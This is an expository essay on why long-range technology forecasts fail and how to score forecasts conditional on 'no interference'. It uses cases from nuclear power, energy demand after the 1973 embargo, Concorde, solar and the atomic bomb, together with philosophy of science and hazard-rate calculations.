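Overestimating the growth in demand could account for much of the error. In the years up to 1972, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. At 7%, it would have multiplied by 6.6 between 1972 and 2000. It actually grew by about 3% a year, which multiplies it by 2.3. If the Commission shared the utilities' expectation, correcting it would reduce the forecast from 825–1,500 gigawatts to roughly 280–520, which is still three to five times too high. The rest of the error must come from the share of the market that reactors were expected to win, which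 depended on both their cost and the rules they had to meet.

### Energy use after the oil embargo

Forecasts of total energy use give a cleaner test, because one shock, the oil embargo, had the largest effect and forecasters revised their figures soon after it. The last official US forecast before the embargo, made in 1972, was that energy use in 2000 would be 201 exajoules (billion billion joules). It assumed growth of 3.6% a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Craig and colleagues give the actual figure as 103 exajoules, or growth of just over 1% a year.

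The 1973 oil embargo is the obvious reason forecasts of American energy use were wrong. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades, but after 1973 it no longer did. Firms and households responded to high prices by using energy more efficiently, and they kept many of those improvements when oil became cheaper again, so the effect on demand was permanent.

But a forecast made after the embargo also missed. In 1975 one of the 1972 forecasters revised the estimate to allow for higher prices and new government policies, and arrived at 172 exajoules. The revision removed 29 of the 98 exajoules of error, or 30%. Some of the remaining 70% may be due to the second oil shock, in 1979, which the 1975 forecast could not have included.

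A forecast from 1979 further weakens the embargo as an explanation for the forecasting errors. The economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were about right, but their forecast of energy consumption, 168 exajoules, was more than 60% too high. Craig and colleagues cite a later study that found such models gave the right consumption for 2000 only if the modeller assumed prices several times higher than the real ones. The main error was in how people would respond to prices, because the models did not allow high prices to speed up the invention of more efficient machines.

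Interference can also make a bad forecast look good. A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, predicted American energy use in 1980 almost exactly, even though it assumed steady growth and did not account for an embargo. Energy use grew faster than the study predicted during the 1960s, then much more slowly after 1973, and the two errors cancelled out by 1980. The study's forecast for 2000 was 141 exajoules, about 37% too high. A test of the 1980 forecast alone would not have shown that the assumption of steady growth had failed.

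The closest forecast of total US energy use in 2000 came from the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who in 1976 described a path on which Americans used energy much more efficiently. He meant to show what was possible if the country chose that path. His total was nearly right, but he also expected far more renewable energy than the country used and no nuclear power, so the total alone makes him look much better informed than the details do.

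Planners at the oil company Shell had considered this kind of disruption before the embargo. They had written scenarios in which a few producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia, gained the power to restrict supply. The scenarios did not include a date, but Shell responded more quickly when the embargo came. A forecaster could similarly have assigned some probability to a long interruption without knowing the year.

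### A ban over land, and subsidies for the Sun

People often blame a law for the failure of supersonic airliners, as they do for that of nuclear power. In the late 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected a market for about 500 of the aircraft by 1990. Congress ended funding for Boeing's version in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and 14 entered airline service.

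The ban mattered because it stopped airlines from using Concorde's speed on routes across the United States. But Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the aircraft in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect. Concorde was expensive to run and carried few passengers. The airlines also knew that restrictions were likely, so the prospect of a ban may still have influenced their decision. An expected change in safety rules can put off a utility in the same way.

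Government decisions made solar power grow faster than forecast. In 2009 the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, but the world passed that figure in 2016. In its reference scenario, the Agency assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and add no new ones. Instead, governments introduced policies that paid generous prices for solar electricity and supported factories.

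The failure of the Agency's premise doesn't fully explain its error, although a defender could blame the premise rather than the analysis. Farmer and Lafond found that solar modules had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected rapid growth even under fairly steady policies. Subsidies also contributed to the trend, because larger orders let manufacturers build bigger factories and learn to produce more cheaply. A subsidy that lowers the cost of solar panels therefore appears in the record as an economic change, as does a rule that raises the cost of reactors.

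### What war sped up and what it set back

The clearest case of an outside event speeding up a technology is the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells had predicted for the 1950s. In 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford predicted that people could get enormous energy from small amounts of matter if they found a way to control radioactive decay, but he gave no date. By the end of the 1930s, research on fission had convinced physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942, and the United States used the bomb less than three years later.

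The Second World War gave atomic bomb research money, priority and an organisation, the Manhattan Project. A peacetime government would probably not have approved these so quickly. The bomb might well have been built without the war, because the physics did not depend on it. How many years the war saved is a guess. A forecaster in 1938 who assumed that nothing would interfere would have had good reasons to choose a much later date.

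The same programme delayed nuclear power. Gielecki and Hewlett note that the urgency of making a weapon made power reactors a lower priority. A reactor first generated electricity in December 1951, nine years after Fermi's experiment, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station reached full power in 1957. If a forecaster in 1939 had predicted dates for both a bomb and a power station, the war would have brought the bomb sooner than predicted and might have delayed the power station past its predicted date.

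Military spending affected which kind of reactor succeeded. In the 1950s governments and companies invested heavily in at least 19 designs, and nobody knew which would suit commercial use. The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines, so the government paid for intensive work on designs cooled by ordinary water. Those designs were the first that engineers could scale up for power stations, and they now dominate the industry worldwide. A forecast that a competing design would succeed would have failed because of this spending, even if a forecast about nuclear power in general held up.

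Early in the twentieth century, Wells wrote that aircraft might have a marginal role by the century's end. About a dozen years later, armies were using them in the First World War, and Craig and colleagues count the forecast as one of his failures. In the same book he predicted motorways and the age of the car very accurately, but he still missed what a war would do for aircraft.

### Stopped, delayed or moved

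The effect of an intervention depends on how long it lasts, how much territory it covers and whether buyers can wait. The ten-month freeze on operating licences after Three Mile Island was only a delay, and several plants opened after it. The number of working American reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, mostly from orders utilities had placed before 1974. Counting only working reactors would therefore have made the industry look healthy for more than a decade after the orders stopped.

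When demand for electricity slowed, some reactor delays turned into cancellations, the Energy Information Administration explains. A utility could preserve a half-built reactor and finish it later, but it had to pay for maintenance every year, and the final cost became less certain the longer it waited. A short postponement was often worth the money. After a long one, coal plants, conservation or a newer technology might be cheaper, so the utility would do better to abandon the project. The same interruption might therefore delay one reactor by two years and lead a utility to cancel another.

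Temporary laws can also become permanent in practice. In 1976 California barred new nuclear sites until the federal government had dealt with reprocessing and waste, and utilities later abandoned four planned reactors in the state partly or wholly because of the ban. Lifting it depended on a permanent store for nuclear waste. By 1994 the store's planned opening had slipped from 1998 to 2010, and it never opened. A forecaster who expected the ban to last a few years would have been wrong by decades.

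Other interventions changed where people used a technology. The ban on overland supersonic flight left Concorde to fly mainly across the Atlantic. After American orders for reactors stopped, construction continued abroad, and by 1993 about three-quarters of the world's reactors were outside the United States. France responded to the oil embargo by speeding up its nuclear programme, and by 2000 it got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. The same embargo helped to reduce American orders, so it alone can't explain what happened in either country.

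A forecast's wording affects whether outside events make it fail. The forecast that the United States would have 825 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 failed badly, but a forecast that some large country would get most of its electricity from reactors by then would have succeeded. None of the peacetime events described here stopped the work in every capable country at once.

### Old assumptions in new forecasts

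Forecasters can't be blamed for failing to predict the month of an embargo, but their forecasts were surprisingly slow to change afterwards. The political scientist William Ascher described this delay in *Forecasting* (1978), a study of fifty years of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's accuracy usually depended more on its core assumptions than on its method. These assumptions were the forecaster's basic beliefs about the setting, such as how fast the population would grow or whether energy would stay cheap. A method works out what follows from those beliefs, so a better method can't correct a forecast that starts from the wrong ones.

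An international institute spent several years and millions of dollars on a model of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, reproduced the model's results almost exactly using a hand calculator and a few of its inputs. He concluded that the projections were opinion, because they followed directly from what the modellers had assumed. A separate study, of utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, found that elaborate statistical models did no better than extending trends and using judgement.

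Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast complicates Ascher's distinction between assumptions and method. Their stated assumptions about prices were nearly right, but the forecast was wrong because the model allowed too little room for new technology. That flaw could be called a faulty method or a faulty assumption inside the method. Ascher's claim is easiest to defend if "core assumptions" includes beliefs built into the equations, but then it is harder to find a large error that the claim would not cover.

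Ascher used the term *assumption drag* for the habit of relying on a premise after evidence has contradicted it. The electricity industry's own forecasts show how slowly this can change. Each year, regional councils of utilities forecast how fast peak demand would grow over the next several years. These are the figures for the East Central region, by the year in which the council prepared them:

| | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
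|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast growth per year | 8.1% | 6.9% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

After 1974, the council lowered its forecast seven times in a row. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If rises and falls were equally likely, seven straight falls would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the council was slow to take in the evidence, although the second oil shock in 1979 brought some new bad news, and the council switched from forecasting six years ahead to ten partway through the series.

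Nuclear forecasts also lagged behind events. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's lowest forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a successor agency cut this to 625 gigawatts in 1975, a reduction of about a quarter. That year, utilities ordered four reactors and cancelled thirteen.

Some caution about new evidence is sensible. In 1975 a forecaster could reasonably have thought that a recession had depressed orders for a year or two, and anyone who rewrote a 25-year forecast after every bad year would often have to change it back. It is hard to tell a pause from a permanent change while it is happening. Ascher doubted that long-range methods would become more accurate, because society changes quickly and in ways nobody anticipates.

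Assumption drag affects how much of a forecast's error can be attributed to an outside event. Suppose an agency publishes a forecast and a war breaks out a year later. The forecast's error may be due to the war. But if the agency publishes a new forecast five years into the war and still assumes peace, the agency is responsible for the second error. A study that blamed the war for both errors would overstate the effect of interference on forecasts, even if it was right about the war's effect on the technology.

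### Can anyone say what share of misses interference caused?

There seems to be no study that counts how many of a large set of failed technology forecasts failed because of outside events. The retrospective studies of accuracy recorded whether a technology arrived, and sometimes when it arrived, but did not sort the failures by cause. The Energy Information Administration's count is the nearest substitute, but it covers only one technology in one country and counts cancelled projects rather than failed forecasts.

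The study also warned against using the count to rank causes. Most of the cancellations had at least two reasons, and separating them would have required examining each decision in detail. The reasons came from rulings by state commissions or directly from the utilities. A utility that wanted customers to cover its losses had to persuade a commission that it had spent the money prudently, so it had some incentive to blame events beyond its control.

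Better records would not remove the problem entirely. A planned reactor might survive either a two-year licensing delay or a fall in demand, but not both. If both happened, the utility would cancel it. The reactor would have opened without the delay, so by that test the delay caused the whole loss. By the same test, so did the fall in demand, and the shares of blame add up to 200%.

Either the delay or the fall in demand alone would have ended a weaker project. Removing only one of them would not have saved it, so by the same test neither deserves any blame, although together they ended the project. Any percentage for "the share due to interference" therefore depends on a rule for dividing joint responsibility, and researchers could reasonably choose different rules.

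Comparisons between places can narrow the range. If one state bans a technology and a similar neighbour doesn't, the difference between them is some evidence of what the ban did. The American and French responses to the embargo can be compared in this way, though the countries differed in many other ways, including who owned the utilities and how much coal they had. When a shock reaches every country at once, this kind of comparison isn't possible.

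The evidence in these cases supports rough judgements about how much outside events mattered, but not an overall percentage. War almost certainly brought the atomic bomb forward. The embargo changed American energy use, but forecasters who knew about it still made most of the original error. Regulation made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but orders began to collapse before the accident that people most often blame, and about four-fifths of the missing capacity never got far enough for anyone to record why it wasn't built.

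## Can a forecast that holds only if nothing interferes be tested?

If nobody can say how many misses interference caused, a forecaster can blame it for any of them. Suppose an engineer wrote in 1990 that a technology would arrive by 2020, "barring disruption", and it did not. Those thirty years contained wars, recessions and many changes of government, so the engineer can blame one of them. If the technology had arrived, the same events would have seemed too minor to mention. If the engineer can decide what "disruption" means after seeing the result, no outcome can refute the forecast, and a success is little evidence for it.

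A forecast with a condition can be tested if the condition is specified in advance. For example, anyone could check in 2020 whether the condition "barring a war between nuclear powers" had been met, without knowing whether the technology had arrived.

### Prophecies and provisos

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued that a theory counts as scientific only if it rules something out. He also distinguished scientific predictions, which are conditional, from historical prophecies, which are not. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* gives the two forms as "if you want A, do B" and "A will happen". Anyone can test the first by doing B and seeing whether A follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought long-range prophecy was legitimate only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these conditions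 closely enough for eclipses to be predicted, but a modern society does not.

An engineer who writes that "the technology will arrive by 2020" is making a prophecy, which becomes a conditional prediction only if it fails and the engineer adds that something interfered. Even a forecast that states its conditions from the start falls short of Popper's model. If it assumes thirty years of peace, for example, nobody can arrange that peace to see what engineers do with it, so we can only wait to see whether it happens.

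Predictions in physics also depend on unstated conditions. In *Provisoes*, the philosopher of science Hempel (1988) gives the example of a bar magnet broken in two. If the halves hang close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism predicts that they will swing into a straight line. A strong outside magnetic field or a draught would spoil the result, and the theory does not rule out either. Hempel called such essential but usually unstated assumptions *provisoes*.

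He thought "other things being equal" was too vague to explain provisos, because it doesn't specify which other things must be equal, or to what. A proviso is an assumption of completeness, meaning that nothing affects the outcome in this particular case except the factors already listed. Whether it holds depends on which factors are present, not on which ones the scientist knows about. So a forecaster who had read everything available in 1990 would still not have met the proviso, since a war in 2005 would break it.

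Hempel concluded that a theory alone does not strictly imply any observation, so no observation strictly refutes it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had hoped to treat the assumption that nothing interferes, which he called the "escape clause", as a matter of probability. Hempel objected that the theory of magnetism contains no estimate of how often draughts occur. Similarly, a model of how engineers improve a battery contains no estimate of how often countries go to war. A forecaster can still get that estimate from another source, such as the history of wars, and publish it beside the forecast.

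### How experts explain their misses

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) shows how experts use escape clauses. Foreign Policy Blogs' *The hazards of expertise* (2007) quotes the critic Louis Menand's summary, in which experts who were wrong claimed that they were "just off on timing", that an improbable event had blindsided them, or that they were almost right. Experts who blame an improbable event are stating the no-interference assumption only after the forecast has failed. Those who say they were off on timing extend the deadline, often without setting a new one. Those who say they were almost right are appealing to events that didn't happen, which nobody can observe.

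*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that the experts often excused their own misses as near misses. Almost none of them argued that other people who had predicted an event that failed to occur deserved the same allowance. If a close call excuses a forecast, it should do so whoever made it. The experts' inconsistency suggests that they chose excuses to protect their own views, though it doesn't show that any particular excuse was false.

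Some experts said they had made "the right mistake", meaning it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tested this by adjusting the scores in their favour. The experts who explained most things by one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, still did worse than the foxes, who drew on many.

The excuses matter because people who accept them learn less. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter by Tetlock, examines how experts reacted when events confirmed or contradicted their conditional forecasts. In the book, he compared how far they changed their minds with how far Bayes' theorem required. For example, an expert might be 80% confident in a theory and think an outcome has a 20% chance if the theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. If the outcome occurs, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%. According to Collins, foxes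 moved an average of 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%, so in this example a fox would end at about 62% and a hedgehog at about 74%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had given, so they did not need an excuse for their forecasts.

### When the excuse is right

Blaming interference is sometimes correct. In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. Some of them kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune. This was a good excuse because it specified the disturbance and led to a prediction that could have failed. Astronomers later proposed another planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit.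 Nobody ever found it, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's theory.

Hempel's other case is less clear-cut. Robert Millikan measured the charges on oil drops and concluded that electric charge comes in whole multiples of one smallest unit. Felix Ehrenhaft kept finding smaller charges in similar experiments. Millikan blamed dust, evaporation and weak batteries, but Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude these and still found smaller charges. Nobody has fully explained why. Millikan prevailed because other people could not generally reproduce Ehrenhaft's results, and because his own ideas succeeded in quite different applications. Yet Millikan left deviant measurements unpublished in his notebooks, sometimes without even a guess at the cause. He was right about the electron, but he relied on an excuse that would have protected a false theory equally well. Hempel concludes that science cannot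 make a general policy of blaming unspecified disturbances.

A forecast about one technology can't be tested by looking for an unseen planet, as an astronomer might, or by repeating an experiment. Friedman notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that when a general loses a battle he expected to win, the standard way to test such an expectation is to assess many judgements together.

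Excuses for missed forecasts can also help estimate how often outside events interfere. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts, misses six, and blames a different outside event each time. Even if every excuse is true, the forecaster has admitted that the no-interference assumption failed in at least six of the ten cases, and should allow for that in the eleventh forecast.

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) checks excuses for missed cost and demand forecasts by looking at the direction of the errors. If honest mistakes and unpredictable events were to blame, the errors should scatter around zero. Only road traffic forecasts came close to this, and the others left out the same risks for decades. The check is weaker for technology because wars and bans probably delay civilian technologies more often than they speed them up. A forecaster who was right about the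 engineering could therefore repeatedly predict dates that were too early. But those dates would still be bad unconditional forecasts, and the forecaster could have corrected them.

### Voiding the forecast

The simplest way to test a conditional forecast is to score it if the condition held and discard it if it didn't. Some betting markets do this by returning everyone's stake when the condition fails. The method is fair to a forecaster who, for example, assumed peace and made no claim about what would happen in a war, but it has three drawbacks.

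Fewer forecasts can be scored if each one applies only when nothing interferes. With a 2% chance of interference each year, that condition holds for thirty years only 55% of the time. With a 5% chance, it holds 21% of the time. A world war could also void an entire collection of forecasts at once.

Voiding forecasts can also bias the sample that remains. Suppose that, without interference, half of a large group of technologies would arrive in year 10 and the other half would not arrive within thirty years. Forecasters give each one a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, so they are perfectly calibrated. Interference, such as a war, has a 2% chance of occurring each year, whatever the state of the technology. If a judge voids a forecast only when interference comes before the technology does, 82% of the successes remain, because they are exposed for ten years, but only 55% of the failures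 remain, because they are exposed for thirty. The success rate among the scored forecasts is then 60%, which makes the forecasters look too cautious. The judge can remove this bias by voiding every forecast in which interference occurs at any time in the thirty years, but this also discards some real successes because of wars that broke out after the technology had arrived.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction if rapid progress provokes bans. Suppose half of the technologies are fast, with a 90% chance of arriving if left alone, and half are slow, with a 30% chance. Without bans, 60% would arrive. If governments ban 60% of the fast ones and 10% of the slow ones, only 48% of the rest arrive, because governments have banned most of the fast ones.

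The forecast "60% if there is no ban" is therefore ambiguous. It may describe only the technologies that governments happen to leave alone, or what would happen if governments left all of them alone. Engineers usually mean the second, but voiding forecasts when a ban occurs tests the first.

The last problem is that people can argue over whether the condition failed. When a forecast is heading for a miss, the forecaster wants it voided and a critic wants it scored, and a condition as vague as "no major disruption" lets both argue their side. A numerical threshold makes such disputes easier to settle, as does having a judge rule on the condition each year, before anyone knows how the forecast will turn out.

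A judge can recover some of the lost evidence by scoring the forecast up to the day the interference began, using the methods for events that have not happened yet. But if rapid progress provoked a ban, those scores would be biased too, because the date when scoring stopped would depend on how close the technology was to being developed.

### Scoring the condition and the outcome separately

No result has to be discarded if the forecaster also gives a probability for the condition and says what to expect if it fails. The forecaster in the first section gave an 80% chance of no interference, a 70% chance of arrival if nothing interfered and a 20% chance if something did, which makes the overall chance of arrival 60%. The table gives the Brier scores for each possible result.

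| What happened | Score for the condition | Score for the outcome, given the condition | Score for the overall 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference, arrived | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| No interference, did not arrive | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Interference, arrived | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Interference, did not arrive | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The second and fourth rows have the same overall score, but the mistakes differ. In the second, the forecaster correctly expected no interference but was too optimistic about the technology. In the fourth, the forecaster did not expect the interference but correctly predicted its effect. Over many forecasts, separate scores would show whether someone is worse at judging engineering or politics. They would be of little use for forecasts about rare conditions, because those conditions would seldom occur.

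Asking for more probabilities can also make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into many scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy. Collins reports that the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 for the simple question, but the total for the scenarios averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1.0, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. A forecast with two branches, one with interference and one without, is much easier to keep consistent than a forecast with a dozen.

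### Rerunning the model with what happened

If the forecast came from a written model, a researcher can rerun the model with the inputs that occurred instead of the ones the forecaster assumed. Suppose a model predicts that the cost of a device falls by 20% each time total production doubles. The forecaster expects five doublings by the deadline, which would cut the cost to 33% of its starting level. A war limits production to three doublings, and the cost falls only to 50%. The published forecast was far too low, but the same model gives 51% for three doublings, so its rule linking production to cost was close to correct.

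Climate science has the best-known test of this kind. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Each projection combined assumptions about future emissions, which depend on economies and governments, with a physical model of how the climate responds. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the temperatures later observed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual influences on the climate, 14 were consistent.

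Hausfather and his coauthors did not run the old programs again. They compared the amount of warming per unit of *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Multiplying that ratio by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a figure that they could compare across models and with observations:

implied response = forcing from doubled CO₂ × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

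The middle scenario that the climate scientist James Hansen published in 1988 projected about 50% more warming than occurred. Much of the excess came from assuming that people would release more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) than they did. Part of the error was due to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to restrict CFCs. The warming his model projected per unit of forcing was close to the observations.

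The improvement from 10 to 14 consistent projections out of 17 is weaker evidence than it would be if the projections were independent, because they all concern the same planet over overlapping decades. Estimates of the actual forcing are also uncertain, which makes it easier for a model to count as consistent. But the adjustment does not guarantee success, since three projections still failed. Hudson and Jorgenson's energy forecast would also fail after a similar adjustment, because it was far too high even with nearly the right prices.

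This test requires a preserved model whose inputs can be changed. Nobody can rerun a 1964 expert panel with a different history. The inputs must also come from outside the process being forecast. In the production example, factories might have made fewer devices because the cost had not fallen as the model predicted. Using the actual production as an input would then hide the model's mistake.

### Forecasts that provoke their own failure

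A forecast can itself cause interference. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, observes that a prediction about society is also a social fact and can affect what people do. It may help bring about what it predicts, as when a forecast of cheap reactors persuades utilities to order them, or it may alarm people into preventing it. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that long-term energy scenarios affect the decisions of governments and investors whether or not they are accurate, and that conflicting scenarios can delay development.

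Suppose an engineer gives a technology a 70% chance of arriving if no government bans it, and no chance if one does. Suppose also that the chance of a ban is half of whatever probability the engineer publishes. Publishing 70% creates a 35% chance of a ban, and the true probability falls to 0.7 × 0.65, or about 46%. To publish a probability p that remains correct after people have read it, the engineer must solve:

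p = 0.7 × (1 − p/2)

The answer is 52%, but sometimes no published figure can match the true chance. This happens if the government bans the technology whenever the published figure is above 50% and otherwise does nothing. Any figure above 50% then makes the true chance zero, and any other figure leaves it at 70%.

The conditional forecast, "70% if there is no ban", avoids this problem because the ban does not change it. But if the ban comes, the judge voids the forecast, so the most alarming forecasts are the most likely to go unscored. An unconditional forecast that provoked the ban gets a poor score, even if its author published it hoping for a ban.

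A judge also can't simply accept that a forecast failed because people heeded its warning, since that would be another escape clause. The claim is more believable if the forecaster named the expected response in advance and the officials who acted cited the forecast. A forecaster could also prevent any reaction by giving the forecast to a judge under seal, but then it wouldn't help anyone who needed the warning.

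### A forecast rewritten

The forecast "Fusion power will arrive by 2050, barring disruption" could be rewritten so that strangers could score it. A fall in investment would not count as a disruption. Investors may leave because the experiments are failing, and that is part of the process being forecast. The probabilities below are only illustrations.

> By 31 December 2050, at least one fusion plant will have supplied a public grid with an average of at least 100 megawatts, net of its own use, for 30 days in a row. The condition is that none of these happens by then: a war between nuclear-armed states that kills more than 100,000 people in a year; laws that stop the construction of fusion plants in the United States, China and the European Union at the same time for two years or more; or a fall of more than 10% in world output from its previous peak. No other event breaks the condition,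 which applies to the whole period even if a plant opens early. The condition has a 75% chance of holding. The chance of such a plant is 40% if the condition holds and 15% if it fails, which makes 34% overall. Three judges, named in an annex with their replacements and data sources, will rule each January on whether the condition held in the previous year. The forecaster has no vote. In January 2051 the judges will score the 75%, the 34%, and whichever of the 40% and the 15% applies.

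## How much does an unstated assumption change the probability?

In the fusion forecast, the condition has a 75% chance of holding until the end of 2050. If the forecast was written in late 2026, that implies a risk of about 1.2% a year that the condition fails. Few forecasters state such a probability, so anyone who wants the unconditional probability usually has to estimate how often interference happens and how it would affect the work.

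### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose interference has a 1% chance of happening in any year, given that it has not happened yet. That 1% is its *hazard rate*. If the rate stays the same, the chance of going n years without interference is 0.99ⁿ. The table gives the chance of no interference for three hazard rates.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
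| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% |

People are bad at this arithmetic, and they err in both directions. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) reviews several experiments. In one, volunteers estimated the chance of avoiding pregnancy over several years with different contraceptives. Only half realised that the chance falls steadily with time, and those who did often underestimated how fast. In another, people considered a house with a 0.5% chance each year of damage from a natural hazard. About one in six failed to see that the chance of its being damaged at least once keeps rising. But the most popular method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gives too high an answer. For a 1% yearly risk over a century, it gives 100% instead of 63%.

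In the study of nuclear proliferation and borders, professional forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years mostly gave it a lower chance within 10 and 25 years than compounding their five-year estimate implies. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the forecasters stayed too close to their first answer. The forecasters may instead have thought that the risk was not constant.

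The same forecasters' answers about nuclear war show how much this can matter over a century. The proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% for the first ten years and 40% for a hundred, which matches a constant risk of about 0.5% a year. The other forecasters gave 13% for the first ten years, which would rise to 75% over a hundred at a constant rate, but their average was 42%. These are group averages, so they don't prove that any individual miscalculated. The probability given by someone who sees a high annual risk quickly approaches 100% and can't rise much further, which holds down the average for later dates.

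### Arrival against interference

The chance of an undisturbed period is only part of the answer, because the technology may arrive before anything disturbs it. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years if nothing interferes, and its hazard rate of arrival, λ, is constant. Without interference, the chance that it has not arrived by year t is e^(−λt). This equals one half when t is 25, so λ = ln 2 / 25, or about 2.8% a year.

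Now add interference that ends the work for good, with a hazard rate of h. The technology can arrive in year t only if neither event has happened earlier, and the chance of that is e^(−(λ+h)t). Multiplying this by λ and adding up every moment from now to year 25 gives:

P = λ/(λ + h) × (1 − e^(−(λ+h)×25))

The part in the large brackets is the chance that at least one of the two events happens within 25 years. The fraction in front is the share of those cases in which arrival comes first.

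If h, the rate of interference, is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that within 25 years either the technology arrives or interference ends its development. Arrival comes first in 73% of those cases, so the probability of arrival is 0.61 × 0.73, or 45%. Out of 100 such technologies, about 45 would arrive, interference would end 16, and 39 would still be in development. If h is 3%, the probability of arrival falls to 37%.

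Multiplying the original 50% by the chance of 25 undisturbed years gives too low a probability, because it counts a technology that arrives in year 8 as a failure if a war breaks out in year 20. The chance of 25 undisturbed years is 78% if the yearly chance of a disruption is 1%, and 47% if it is 3%. Multiplying therefore gives 39% and 24%, which are 6 and 13 percentage points too low.

The shortcut is right for a technology that cannot arrive early. If the work takes exactly 25 years and the only doubt is whether the result will function, interference could end the work at any point in those 25 years, and 39% is correct. If the possible arrival dates are spread evenly over years 15 to 25, the answer is 41%. A constant hazard suits a technology that depends on a discovery better than one that needs decades of construction, so the true figure for large engineering projects may be close to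 the shortcut's.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for *competing risks*, such as a patient's risks of dying from lung cancer and from something else. *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) examined 50 studies from leading medical journals. In 24, researchers estimated the risk of one outcome with a method that treats patients who died of other causes as if they had dropped out of the study. This method overstates how many patients will experience the outcome. Similarly, if interference can only stop technologies, a forecast that assumes no interference overstates how many will arrive.

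Koller and colleagues also explain why nobody can fully check the original 50%. It describes a world without the competing event, which depends on how the event was avoided. If a new chemotherapy prevented all deaths from lung cancer, deaths from other causes might stay the same. If everyone gave up smoking instead, fewer people would also die of heart disease. Similarly, in a world without war, rival countries might have made peace and shared their research, or they might have deterred each other by spending heavily on weapons. The formula also assumes that whatever brings the technology closer has no effect on the chance of interference, and nobody can test that assumption from the data.

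### A stop or a delay

Most interruptions to work on nuclear power and supersonic flight did not end the work everywhere. Suppose instead that each interference halts the work for a fixed number of years, after which it resumes at the old rate until it is finished or something halts it again. The table shows how this changes the 50% probability.

| Chance of interference a year | Five-year halt | Ten-year halt | Permanent stop |
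|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 47% | 45% |
| 3% | 45% | 42% | 37% |

If the chance of interference is 3% a year, five-year halts lower the probability of arrival by 5 percentage points, and permanent stops lower it by 13. The difference is greater for the date by which the technology has an even chance of arriving. Five-year halts move that date from year 25 to between years 28 and 29. With permanent stops there is no such date, because the technology has only a 48% chance of ever arriving.

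Some real interruptions fall between these two kinds, and their effects lie between the columns. A halt can scatter a research team or let a competing technology take the market, as happened to some half-built reactors during long postponements. A forecaster who expects interference but doesn't say how long it will last omits the more important number.

### When progress attracts interference

The calculation so far assumes the same risk every year, but governments have little reason to ban something that nobody expects soon. Suppose they leave the work alone until the technology is five years from completion, and then have a 5% chance each year of banning it for good. The probability of arrival falls to 40%, compared with 45% when the risk is constant, even though five years at 5% carry the same total risk as 25 years at 1%.

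Timing is again the reason. Under a constant risk, a technology that arrives in year 8 has faced only eight years of danger. Under the late risk, it and every other technology that arrives after the fifth year must first get through all five dangerous years. A forecaster who saw an early decade without bans and concluded that h was close to zero would also be wrong about the dangerous years.

Interference can also speed up a technology, as war did with the atomic bomb, so a model that treats every disturbance as a loss will be too pessimistic for some technologies. Suppose interference has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and is equally likely to end the work for good or to triple the technology's hazard rate, as a crash programme might. If nothing else interferes afterwards, the chance of arrival within 25 years is 50%, the same as with no interference.

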